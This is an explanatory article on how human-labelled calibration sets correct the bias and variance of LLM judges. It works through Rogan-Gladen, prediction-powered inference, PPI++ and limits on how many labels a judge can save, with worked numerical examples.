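# Whether more labelled data reduces the error of automated LLM judges

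## How a judge's error is measured against human labels

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another model's outputs. Developers use judges because testing a model produces far more text than people can read. A safety test, for example, may use thousands of prompts, and someone has to check each reply for harmful help. A judge can grade all the replies faster and for less money than experts can, but it makes mistakes, some of them consistently in one direction. Developers therefore have people grade a sample of the outputs too, and compare the two sets of grades. How much a larger human sample reduces the judge's error depends on the kind of error and on what the grades are used for.

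*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) was an early proposal to use LLMs to judge answers to open-ended questions. Older metrics grade these answers badly because they measure similarity to a reference answer, which open-ended questions mostly lack. Some researchers, including Dubois, Coppock and colleagues in *Skewed Score* (2025), call such a judge an autograder. The model being tested is called the evaluated model. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) formally defines a judge as a function ŷ = J(x, C), which takes an item x and a context C, such as a grading rubric, and returns a verdict ŷ.

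The judge's verdict may be a pass or a fail, a score (say from 1 to 10), or a preference between two answers to the same question. Preferences require comparing every pair of models, which means 45 pairs for ten models and 4,950 for a hundred. Scores don't require these comparisons, but they are likely to shift more than preferences do when a developer changes the judge model.

The mathematics is simplest for a verdict with two values, and the other forms can be reduced to this one. A preference becomes binary if "positive" means that answer A won, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the same formulas then hold for a win rate. A score becomes binary once someone sets a pass mark, but this step can go badly wrong. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, imagine five AI-written summaries of legal cases. On a scale from 1 to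 9, where 7 is good enough to use, a worker scores them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. A judge gives each summary four points less, so its scores run from 1 to 5. The judge ranks the summaries in the same order as the worker, but it fails all five, while the worker passes three.

### Where the labels come from and what they are for

A reference label is a grade that the developer treats as the truth. It may come from one careful person, such as the researcher Dubois and colleagues describe, who grades 100 answers against her own rubric and then runs the autograder on the same 100. It may also come from the public, as in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, or from the answer key of an exam. In each case, the developer assumes that the labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the labels contain mistakes, the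 judge's measured error rates describe its agreement with the annotator, not with the correct answer.

Developers can use labels in three ways. They can correct an average without changing the individual verdicts. They can change the verdicts, either by retraining the judge or by fitting a rule that converts its scores into better ones. They can also measure how often the judge errs. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, call the labelled items used for this last purpose a golden set.

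It isn't safe to use the same labels for every purpose, because a rule fitted to certain items will look better on those items than on new ones. Collot and colleagues therefore want one set of labels for choosing a judge's pass mark and another for testing it. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, express the label budget as the sum of the labels used to propose combinations of judges, to fit the rule that turns the judges' outputs into a prediction, and to choose among the results. Anyone recommending more labels therefore needs to specify how the extra ones will be used.

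Developers often want to know an average, such as the share of replies that are harmful or the share of answers that are correct. Sometimes they need a verdict on one output, because a filter must block or release that reply. A judge can be good for one of these purposes and nearly useless for the other.

A judge's average score can match the human average even when its individual verdicts carry almost no information. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge configurations with ratings from US workers, who had graded AI answers to tasks from occupations they knew. Before any correction, the judges' estimates of the share of acceptable answers ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, while the workers put it at 61.1%. Lyu and Thompson then fitted a calibration curve on labels, which brought the average score within 0.003 points of the workers' average for every configuration with near-complete coverage. Yet the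 best of these corrected scores explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. Noise in the human ratings may explain part of this shortfall, since only one worker rated each answer. When Lyu and Thompson calibrated the probability of acceptance directly, the error in the overall share fell to 0.1 percentage points or less, but a constant fitted to the labels without any judge did about as well.

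### The error of an average

Write θ for the true rate, for example the true share of correct answers. An estimate of θ can go wrong in two ways. Its *bias* is the gap between θ and the value that the method would give on average over many repeated samples. Its *variance* measures how far the estimate scatters from one sample to the next. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) gives the standard identity that joins them:

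mean squared error = variance + bias²

The simplest estimate is the raw judge score, the uncorrected share of test items that the judge marks positive. "Positive" means whatever the test counts, such as "correct" or "harmful". The raw score's bias depends on the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of truly positive items it marks positive, and its *specificity*, the share of truly negative items it marks negative. *Youden's J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It equals 0 for a judge that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect judge.

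Accuracy can be misleading when few replies break a policy. Collot and colleagues describe a set of 1,000 replies, of which 83 broke a policy. Judge A caught 63 of the 83 and wrongly flagged 133 of the rest. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B has the higher accuracy, at 0.90 against 0.85, but a judge that never flagged anything would score higher still, at 0.917. Judge A has the higher Youden's J, at 0.61 against 0.49.

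The expected raw score follows from counting where positive verdicts come from. Truly positive items make up a share θ of the test set, and the judge marks a fraction of them, equal to its sensitivity, as positive. Truly negative items make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the judge wrongly marks a fraction of them, equal to 1 − specificity, as positive. Adding the two gives the expected raw score p:

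p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

This is only the law of total probability, and it holds whatever the reason for the judge's mistakes.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Out of 10,000 answers, the judge passes 5,400 of the 6,000 correct ones and 1,200 of the 4,000 wrong ones. That makes 6,600 passes, a raw score of 0.66, so the judge bias is +0.06.

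Now put a confidence interval around that score in the usual way. The standard error is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 10,000), or about 0.0047, and the 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side. It runs from about 0.651 to 0.669. The truth, 0.60, is well outside it, and extra test items do not bring it back in:

| Test items without labels | 95% interval around a raw score of 0.66 | Contains the true rate of 0.60? |
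|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.567 to 0.753 | yes |
| 1,000 | 0.631 to 0.689 | no |
| 10,000 | 0.651 to 0.669 | no |
| 1,000,000 | 0.659 to 0.661 | no |

The smallest test's interval contains the true value only because it is so wide. With about 240 items or more, an interval centred on 0.66 excludes the true value. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, makes the same point about tests that compare two versions of a product: if the judge is biased towards one of them, "more tasks merely make the biased estimate more precise".

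Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge with these same two error rates. They tried 21 true rates from 0 to 1, with 1,000 test items each time and 10,000 repetitions. The nominal 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the 21 values.

Those exceptions are worth a closer look. The formula for p rearranges into a straight line:

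p = (1 − specificity) + J × θ

For this judge, the expected raw score is 0.3 + 0.6θ, which equals the evaluated model's true accuracy at θ = 0.75. The judge overestimates accuracy below that point and underestimates it above. A model that is right 20% of the time gets an expected score of 0.42, while one that is right 90% of the time gets 0.84. At exactly 0.75, the wrongful passes and wrongful fails cancel, so the raw score has no bias even though 15% of the verdicts are wrong. Judge bias therefore depends on both the judge and the evaluated model, and a small bias does not show that the verdicts are accurate.

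The slope matters when developers compare models. If two models truly differ by 10 percentage points, this judge shows an expected difference of 6. Collot and colleagues argue for choosing judges by J because a higher J preserves more of the true difference. This is a good argument for comparisons, but a higher J does not necessarily bring an uncorrected score closer to the true rate. In their example, 8.3% of replies broke the policy. Judge A, which has the higher J, flags 19.6% of replies, while Judge B flags 11.6%.

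Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with the reference labels at a rate r can still have a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. The judge in the worked example agrees with the labels on 82% of items, and its bias is only 0.06 because its wrongful passes and wrongful fails partly cancel. If all its mistakes were wrongful passes, with the same 82% agreement, it would report a pass rate of 0.78, a bias of 0.18. The example's J of 0.6 is near the top of the range that Fiedler found, 0.09 to 0.67, for two judges each grading two models on exam questions in mathematics and biology.

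*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the data a developer usually has: a large test set with only judge verdicts, and a small calibration set with both a verdict and a reference label for each item. The test set alone gives a precise but biased estimate. Using only the human labels avoids the bias, but the estimate varies widely. With 200 labels and a true rate of 0.60, its 95% interval extends about 0.07 on each side. In the worked example, though, the judge's bias is large enough that the raw score from 10,000 verdicts has the same mean squared error as an estimate from about 66 human labels alone.

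The calibration set shows how often the judge errs in each direction. A correction can then remove the bias; prediction-powered inference (PPI), for instance, subtracts the bias measured on that set. The correction is itself uncertain because it is estimated from a limited number of labels. If 100 of the labelled items are truly positive and the judge's true sensitivity is 0.9, the estimated sensitivity has a standard error of 0.03. Halving that standard error takes 400 truly positive items.

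### The error of a single verdict

When individual verdicts matter, wrong passes and wrong fails don't cancel out as they can in an average. The natural measure is therefore *risk*, which for pass-or-fail verdicts is the probability that the verdict on a new item is wrong. Suppose a developer uses labels to fit a rule that takes what is known about an item (the judge's verdict, its score, perhaps the text itself) and returns an improved verdict. How low can that rule's risk go?

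von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, compare three rules. One is the rule that the developer actually fitted. Another is the best rule of the same form, which the developer would find with unlimited labels. The last is the Bayes classifier, the best rule of any form, which always picks the likelier label given what it sees. The differences between them split the risk:

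risk of the fitted rule = irreducible error + approximation error + estimation error

*Irreducible error* is the risk of the Bayes classifier. It is above zero whenever the available information leaves the label uncertain. For example, if 60% of people 1.70 metres tall were men, the best possible guess at such a person's sex from height alone would be wrong 40% of the time.

In the worked example, suppose the rule uses only the judge's pass or fail verdict. Of the 6,600 answers the judge passed, 5,400 (82%) are correct, and of the 3,400 it failed, 2,800 (82%) are wrong. The best rule is therefore to leave every verdict unchanged, which gives 1,800 errors in 10,000 items. A million labels would correct the average almost perfectly but would not improve any individual verdict. The minimum error drops if the rule uses more information, such as the judge's numerical score or the answer itself,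 but some error can remain, for instance where people disagree about the right grade.

*Approximation error* is the extra risk that comes from the form of the rule. For example, if a judge is too lenient with long answers and too harsh with short ones, a correction that adds the same amount to every score cannot fix both errors, however precisely the labels determine that amount.

*Estimation error* comes from fitting the rule on a finite sample. For a rule of a given form, it is the only one of the three that depends on the number of labels.

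The qualification about form matters because developers with more labels can use more flexible rules. Zhu and colleagues studied this for panels of several judges. The most flexible rule is a table with one cell for every combination of verdicts, which can express any pattern. But seven pass-or-fail judges have 128 possible combinations, and each cell needs its own labels. On four real benchmarks, simpler ways of combining the judges had the lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11. On artificial data whose labels depended on an interaction among six judges, the table had the lower error once the labels covered its cells, with its mean squared error falling from 0.224 to 0.061. More labels can thus reduce approximation error indirectly, by making a more flexible rule practical, but they do not reduce irreducible error.

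Judge bias is a gap between two averages. It is different from approximation error, which statisticians often also call "bias". They often call estimation error "variance", although *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that the approximation-estimation and bias-variance pairs are similar but not identical.

### Three views of what labels can do

Researchers draw different conclusions, partly because they have different goals. Lee and colleagues hold that a fairly small calibration set of labels is enough to remove the bias from a judge's average and to give the result a valid confidence interval. Dorner and colleagues hold that evaluation still depends mainly on the labels, because no method of removing the bias can save more than half of them when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Others hold that labels cannot remove part of the error, either because experts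 really disagree or because several judges make the same mistakes. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates expert disagreement from gaps in the judge's knowledge, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) examines the mistakes that judges share.

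## The case that labels remove a judge's average bias

A developer can get an accurate average score from an inaccurate judge by measuring the judge's average error and correcting for it. The imaginary judge scored every legal summary four points lower than the human worker did, so a single labelled summary is enough to measure its error, and adding four points to its average gives the worker's average exactly. Real judges err less regularly, so one label isn't enough. But the irregular part of the error averages out as labels accumulate, leaving the average error, which the developer can subtract without knowing why the judge errs.

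Statisticians have several ways to subtract a judge's average bias. All of them use a test set of n items and a calibration set of m items, but they differ considerably in how many labels they need.

### Solving for the true rate

The oldest method starts from the straight line that links the expected raw score p to the true rate θ. With q₁ for the judge's sensitivity, q₀ for its specificity and J for Youden's J, the line is p = (1 − q₀) + Jθ. Solving for θ gives

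θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. The developer calculates p from the test set, q₁ from the m₁ labelled items that are truly positive, and q₀ from the m₀ that are truly negative. In the running example (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7), the raw score of 0.66 becomes (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.60, the true rate.

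Each of the three inputs is an estimate, and each passes its error on. If the estimate of p is off by a small amount e, the answer moves by e/J. The same slip in specificity moves the answer by (1 − θ)e/J, and in sensitivity by −θe/J. The three errors are independent, so their squares add:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

If the developer knew the judge's two error rates exactly, the last two terms would be zero, and 10,000 test items would give a standard error of 0.008 with no new labels. The developer needs labels only to estimate those two rates.

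Correcting the judge's average bias with labels also adds variance. Suppose the developer has 100 labels, 60 on correct answers and 40 on wrong ones, and a test set so large that the first term is negligible. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of 0.062, while the plain average of the same 100 labels has a standard error of 0.049. The developer would get a better estimate by averaging the labels and not using the judge at all. The corrected estimate is worse because its variance is divided by J², which multiplies it by 2.8 when J is 0.6 and by 25 when J is 0.2.

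### Subtracting the measured bias

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids that division. It doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity at all. It compares the judge's average with the human average on the calibration set, and subtracts the difference from the raw score:

PPI estimate = judge's average on the test set − (judge's average − human average on the calibration set)

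Suppose the judge passes 66 of the 100 labelled answers and people pass 60. The measured bias is 0.06, and subtracting it changes a raw score of 0.66 on the test set to 0.60.

The variance has two parts because the two sets are independent. The first is the ordinary sampling variance of the raw score, p(1 − p)/n. For the second, look at the judge's error on one labelled item. It is +1 for a wrongful pass, −1 for a wrongful fail and 0 otherwise. Its average is the bias b. Its square is 1 whenever judge and label disagree, so its variance is the disagreement rate d minus b². Together:

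variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here d is 0.18 and b is 0.06, so the second numerator is 0.1764. With 100 labels and a very large test set, the standard error is 0.042, somewhat smaller than with labels alone.

Chen and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for every n and m, whatever the judge's error rates. If a coin flip replaces the judge, the estimate stays unbiased, but its standard error with 100 labels rises to 0.070 because PPI gives the judge's verdicts full weight even when they are pure noise.

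### Giving the judge the weight it deserves

PPI++ fixes this by adding a weight, λ:

PPI++ estimate = human average on the calibration set + λ × (judge's average on the test set − judge's average on the calibration set)

Suppose the labelled answers happen to be better than usual, so that the judge passes 70% of them but only 66% of the test set. The human average is then probably too high as well, and the formula lowers it by λ times four points. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, so the developer is free to pick the one with the smallest variance:

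λ = covariance of verdict and label / [ (1 + m/n) × variance of the verdict ]

In the example the covariance is 0.144 and the variance of the verdict is 0.2244, so with a very large test set the best weight is 0.64. The variance at that weight depends on ρ², the squared correlation between verdicts and labels:

variance = [ θ(1 − θ)/m ] × [ 1 − ρ² × n/(n + m) ]

The first bracket is the variance from using labels alone, and the second accounts for how much the judge reduces it. When ρ² is 0.385, the standard error for 100 labels is 0.038.

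The *efficient-influence-function* (EIF) estimator reaches the same result by a different calculation. It first uses the calibration set to estimate how often answers with each verdict are correct. In the example, 82% of the answers that the judge passes are correct, as are 18% of those it fails. The estimator then counts each pass as 0.82 of a correct answer and each fail as 0.18, averages over all the items, and adds the average remaining error on the labelled ones. The difference between 0.82 and 0.18 is 0.64, which equals λ.

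Chen and colleagues show that no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance than this one in large samples, as long as the items to label are chosen at random. For pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight has the same large-sample variance. So does maximum likelihood, which finds the true pass rate and judge error rates that make the observed data most probable. Plain PPI has a larger variance, and Rogan-Gladen has the largest of the four unless the judge is perfect.

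PPI++ and the EIF estimator no longer tie when judges give scores. PPI++ assumes that each extra point from the judge reflects the same increase in true quality, whereas the EIF estimator can fit a curved relationship. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge with three ratings and made the top rating stand for far more quality than the other two. All the corrected intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but the ones built on a flexible curve were narrowest.

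### Why the labels set the pace

This is how the methods compare on the running example with a very large test set:

| Method | Standard error, 100 labels | 95% interval, 100 labels | Standard error, 400 labels | 95% interval, 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.049 | ± 0.096 | 0.024 | ± 0.048 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.062 | ± 0.121 | 0.031 | ± 0.061 |
| PPI | 0.042 | ± 0.082 | 0.021 | ± 0.041 |
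| PPI++ or EIF | 0.038 | ± 0.075 | 0.019 | ± 0.038 |

Quadrupling the number of labels, m, roughly halves the width of every interval, because the variance falls as 1/m and the width is proportional to its square root. Adding judge verdicts shrinks only the part of the variance that falls as 1/n, where n is the number of verdicts, and that part is usually tiny already. With 10,000 test items and 100 labels, it is about 1% of the PPI variance. Increasing the test items to a million lowers the standard error from 0.0423 to 0.0420, while increasing the labels to 400 instead lowers it to 0.0215.

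The interval narrows only with the square root of the number of labels, so high precision requires many labels. An interval of plus or minus one percentage point would take about 5,700 labels with PPI++, compared with 9,200 with labels alone.

Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, found this plateau on a product-search benchmark when estimating the share of the top four search results that were relevant. With 30 labelled queries alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 more queries reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 labelled queries would have achieved without a judge. But 3,000 judged queries, or 100 per labelled query, reduced it nearly as much. The full run cost $946, about $900 of which went to judgments that barely reduced the error further.

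Divekar also reports a case where the correction changed a decision. In a live search system, the judge overrated three versions by similar amounts and couldn't tell them apart. A corrected estimate from 100 labels and 8,400 judgments ranked them, and a test on real customers confirmed the ranking. This is one case, but it is what we would expect if labels remove a judge's average bias.

### Tests on simulated and real judges

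Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan-Gladen correction on the simulated judge whose raw intervals almost never contained the true rate. With 200 labels and 1,000 test items, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at all 21 true rates. They then used votes from Chatbot Arena as reference labels, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random tenth of the votes as the calibration set. Across 100 random splits, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time and were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

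The evidence that labels remove the average bias is very strong, but it is less clear that the corrected scores are more useful. Lee and colleagues also checked how often the scores put all six models in the right order. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never did, while the corrected scores did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores gave the right order in 86% of splits and the corrected scores in only 46%. Correction can make the ranking worse because a bias that affects all models alike doesn't change their order, while a correction fitted separately to each model adds noise to each score. When the calibration share rose to 40%, the corrected scores gave the right order more often than the raw scores, in 75% of splits compared with 61%. A developer who has few labels and only wants a ranking may be better off with the biased scores.

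Lee and colleagues also compared their correction with using the labels alone. For a very large test set, the variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate equals that of labels alone multiplied by (1 − ρ²)/ρ², so the judge helps only if ρ² is above one half. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true rate is 0.5, this requires an accuracy above 85%. None of seven judges had a high enough ρ² on Chatbot Arena, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons. Lee and colleagues hold that nobody can report a judge's results correctly without a labelled calibration set.

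Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations where 20, 100 or 200 of 2,000 items had labels. The PPI++ and EIF intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. Rogan-Gladen did worst with weak judges. At a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, its intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

Their real data were Chatbot Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 against three rivals, with 41 to 49 labels in each comparison. The 90% intervals from PPI++, EIF and maximum likelihood were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, and those from PPI were 0.35 to 0.44 wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so they covered nearly every possible win rate.

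Chen and colleagues did not include an estimate from labels alone in this comparison. The textbook formula gives a confidence interval 0.24 to 0.26 wide for samples of that size, so even the best corrections seem to have gained nothing from the judges. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. PPI++ is guaranteed to do no worse than labels alone only when the sample is large, and 45 labels is too few.

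### Dividing labels between positive and negative cases

The Rogan-Gladen variance has separate terms for positive and negative labels, so their proportions matter. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when

m₀/m₁ = [ (1 − θ)/θ ] × √[ q₀(1 − q₀) / ( q₁(1 − q₁) ) ]

The developer should allocate more labels to the more common class and to the class where the judge is less reliable. Since θ is unknown, Lee and colleagues offer a version of the formula for nearly perfect judges that replaces θ with the raw score and puts the ratio of the two error rates under the root. Their procedure estimates those error rates from a small pilot, for instance ten labels of each class, and then allocates the remaining labels. In their simulations, this gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

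An equal split is a weak baseline, however. In the running example, the best allocation is almost equal, and it lowers the standard error only from 0.062 with a random draw to 0.061. If just 10% of answers were correct, the standard error with 100 labels would be 0.097 for an equal split, 0.080 for Lee and colleagues' rule and 0.074 for a simple random draw, which puts most labels on the more common class. Using the labels alone, without the judge, would give 0.030.

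An answer's class is unknown until someone labels it, so filling a quota for a rare class means labelling many answers and setting most of them aside. Allocating labels by class therefore makes most sense when the classes are known in advance, for example when a developer has planted wrong answers to test the judge.

### When labels number in the dozens

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) explains why PPI++ performs worse than expected with 15 to 50 labels. The developer has to estimate λ from those same labels, and the usual formulas treat this noisy estimate as exact. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, includes two fixes for this.

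The package first resamples the labelled items with replacement 800 times and records how often the judge's weight is at least one half. It then pulls the estimated λ towards that share. With m labels, the estimate has a weight of m/(m + 20), so the pull is strong at 15 labels and weak at 500. Finally, the package widens the interval to allow for the remaining uncertainty in λ.

Arawjo checked the repaired method by counting false positives, cases where a test finds a difference between two systems when none exists. At the conventional 5% level, each of the nine common tests should produce a false positive 5% of the time. On simulated judges, with items chosen at random for labelling, the false positive rates averaged between 4.4% and 5.3% for the corrected tests and between 15% and 17% for the same tests on raw judge scores. On real judges, the rates were 4.3% to 5.9% for the corrected tests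 and 57% to 97% for the raw scores. Those last figures come from a deliberately harsh set-up in which a different judge graded each group.

For ratings from 1 to 5, false positives from raw scores peaked when standard measures of the judge's agreement with people were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually describe as almost perfect. The noise in an erratic judge's scores hides its bias, but a consistent judge's scores have so little noise that even a small bias looks like a real difference.

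One of Arawjo's demonstrations shows labels at their best. In simulated data, a plainer writing style improves an AI system's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25, but the plainer answers are shorter, and the judge gives longer answers higher scores. On 60 items per version, the judge's raw scores show no difference (−0.08). With labels on just 15 items per version, the corrected estimate is +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Nobody had to suspect the length bias for the labels to correct it.

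Arawjo derives some rules of thumb from the simulations. The package does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system under comparison. A judge becomes worthwhile at a ρ² of about 0.4, where the labels are as useful as roughly one and a half times as many labels without a judge. It isn't worth using below 0.2.

If the judge and people agree on all 30 labelled items, the correction estimates zero error with zero uncertainty, even though 30 matches are compatible with a disagreement rate of nearly 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

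Another way to cope with scarce labels is to rule out implausible error rates for the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate and the judge's two error rates together by maximum likelihood, but keeps the error rates within set bounds. In principle, the bounds could come from outside knowledge and stand in for missing labels. In the paper's experiments, they come from the same human labels, so the method makes better use of the labels but doesn't replace them. Each bound is a range that should contain the true value with 75% probability.

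On toxic comments and unsafe model replies, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++ and similar methods, the same reduction that 10% more labels would achieve. When Shen and colleagues also split the items by the judge's confidence and fitted each group separately, the reduction reached about 30%, mostly when there were few labels.

Unlike labels, bounds from outside could introduce a bias that a larger test set wouldn't remove. Suppose a developer fixes the example judge's specificity at 0.75 when it is really 0.70. With a very large test set, the estimate settles at 0.631, which is a bias of 0.031. This might be a reasonable choice for a developer with 50 labels, since the bias is smaller than the noise it replaces. Beyond about 156 labels, PPI++ has the lower mean squared error, and its advantage grows with each additional label.

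### What the subtraction takes for granted

This argument depends on conditions that a large calibration set doesn't guarantee. Most importantly, the labelled items must be a random sample of the items the judge is grading. Reviewers often break this condition without noticing, by labelling replies that look suspicious or are quick to check.

Suppose the calibration set in the example contains equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, while 60% of the test answers are correct. The judge's bias on the calibration set is then 0.10 instead of 0.06. However many labels the developer collects, PPI converges to 0.56 and PPI++ to about 0.54. Rogan-Gladen still gives 0.60, because it uses the judge's separate error rates on correct and wrong answers, not the proportion of each in the calibration set. This is the best argument for Rogan-Gladen, and it may be why Chen and colleagues, in a summary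 for lay readers, call the PPI approach "often, though not always" the more reliable one. But Rogan-Gladen works only if those error rates are the same in both sets, which is far from certain if the answers differ in length or style, or come from another model.

Arawjo's simulations suggest how much non-random labelling harms the corrected tests. On average the tests performed fairly well, with false-positive rates between 4.7% and 6.3%, but in each test's worst scenario the rate was between 18% and 59%.

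The labels must also be separate from any used to tune the judge. Arawjo considers it cheating even to glance at the disagreements and then adjust the judge's prompt.

Finally, the labels have to be right, because all these methods move the judge's average towards the annotators' average. If the annotators wrongly reject one correct answer in ten, the estimate in the example approaches 0.54 instead of 0.60. With 100 labels, the PPI++ interval is wide enough to contain the true rate more often than not, but with 5,000 labels it almost never contains it.

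## The case that labels do most of the work and the judge saves few of them

In the running example, the judge lowers the number of labels needed for a margin of one percentage point from about 9,200 to about 5,700. This is a real saving, but the developer still has to pay for most of the labels. Dorner and colleagues argue that developers should rarely expect a much larger saving, and that there is a hard limit on it when the model under test is at least as good as the judge. This is often true of new models, which are the ones developers most need to test.

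### How far a judge can stretch a set of labels

Dorner and colleagues measure the saving in labels with the *sample efficiency factor*, τ. It is the variance of the estimate from labels alone, divided by the variance of the estimate that also uses the judge. A factor of 1.5 means that 100 labels with the judge give an estimate as precise as 150 labels without it.

With unlimited judge verdicts, the variance of PPI++ at its best weight is the labels-only variance times 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between verdict and label. Therefore

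τ ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

and the share of labels saved is at most ρ². The judge in the running example has a ρ² of 0.385, which gives a factor of 1.63. A factor of ten would take a ρ² of 0.9. If the evaluated model is right half the time, that means a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of about 97%.

More verdicts can't raise this ceiling, because part of the variation in the labels is unrelated to the verdicts, and only more labels can average it out.

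Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail scores, no unbiased estimate has a lower variance than PPI++ at its best weight. The proof uses the Cramér-Rao bound, which limits how precisely any unbiased method can estimate a quantity from given data. The result assumes that the developer labels a random sample and uses only the verdicts and labels, not the items' content.

The same rule holds for other kinds of grading. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) studies comparisons between two translation systems whose output people score on a scale. The share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the difference in human scores and the difference in automatic scores. Because the correlation is squared, even a metric that tends to prefer the worse translation can save labels.

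### Why the factor is at most two for a strong model

Let b be the share of items on which the evaluated model succeeds. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge agrees with the labels at a rate of at least 0.5 and at most b, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and τ is at most 2.

They prove the result for pass-or-fail verdicts by searching through all possible error rates. There is a shorter proof, similar to the one they use for graded scores.

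Under this condition, the judge is wrong at least as often as the evaluated model is. Guessing that every answer is correct would therefore produce no more mistakes than using the judge. The two methods differ only on the answers that the judge marks wrong, so at least half of those answers must be correct. At least half of the answers that the judge marks right are correct too.

Among answers with the same verdict, let r be the share that are right. The variance of their labels is r(1 − r), which is at least (1 − r)/2 because r is at least one half. Averaged over both verdicts, the remaining variance is at least (1 − b)/2. The total variance of the labels is b(1 − b), so the fraction remaining, 1 − ρ², is at least 1/(2b). So τ is at most 2b, which is always below 2.

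The ceiling is 1.84 for a model that succeeds on 92% of items. To reach it, a judge would have to fail every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones.

Most judges fall well short of that. Suppose the model is right on 920 of 1,000 answers, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.325. It passes 874 of the right answers and fails 26 of the wrong ones, so it agrees with the labels 90% of the time. But 64% of the answers it fails are right, compared with 94% of those it passes, so a "fail" is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. Here ρ² is about 0.08, so the judge saves about 8% of the labels, and 100 labels with the judge are worth 109 without it.

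Even this small gain depends on choosing the right correction. With 100 labels, the labels alone would give a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. Plain PPI, which gives the judge's verdicts full weight, would raise it to 3.2, and the Rogan-Gladen correction would raise it to 9.0.

The ceiling is lower still when the evaluated model is strictly better than the judge, meaning that the model is right wherever the judge is right. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the judge grades by answering the question itself. Whenever the evaluated model is wrong, the judge is wrong too, so it gives the same answer and misses the mistake. Dorner and colleagues show that the factor is then at most 1.125.

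### Why high agreement is not enough

Developers often justify a judge by its agreement with people. But agreement doesn't determine how biased the judge is or how many labels it saves. These three judges all agree with the labels on 90% of the same 1,000 answers, 920 of which are right:

| Right answers failed | Wrong answers passed | Bias of the raw score | ρ² | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
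| 100 | 0 | −10 points | 0.40 | 1.66 |
| 46 | 54 | +0.8 points | 0.08 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 80 | +6 points | 0.002 | 1.00 |

The judge with the largest bias saves the most labels. A developer can measure and subtract its bias, and its verdicts are informative because it catches every wrong answer. The judge with a bias of less than one point looks best before correction but adds little afterwards.

A judge can have high agreement and no bias and still have no value. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge passes 95% of its answers at random, the judge's verdicts match the correct labels on 90.5% of items, and the raw score is correct on average. But the verdicts contain no information about which answers are right, so τ is exactly 1. The developer can't rely on the raw score either, because without labels nobody would know that its bias was zero.

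Youden's J is a better guide. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a judge that does no worse than chance, ρ² lies between 4b(1 − b)J² and J. In their experiments, the actual savings were much closer to the lower bound.

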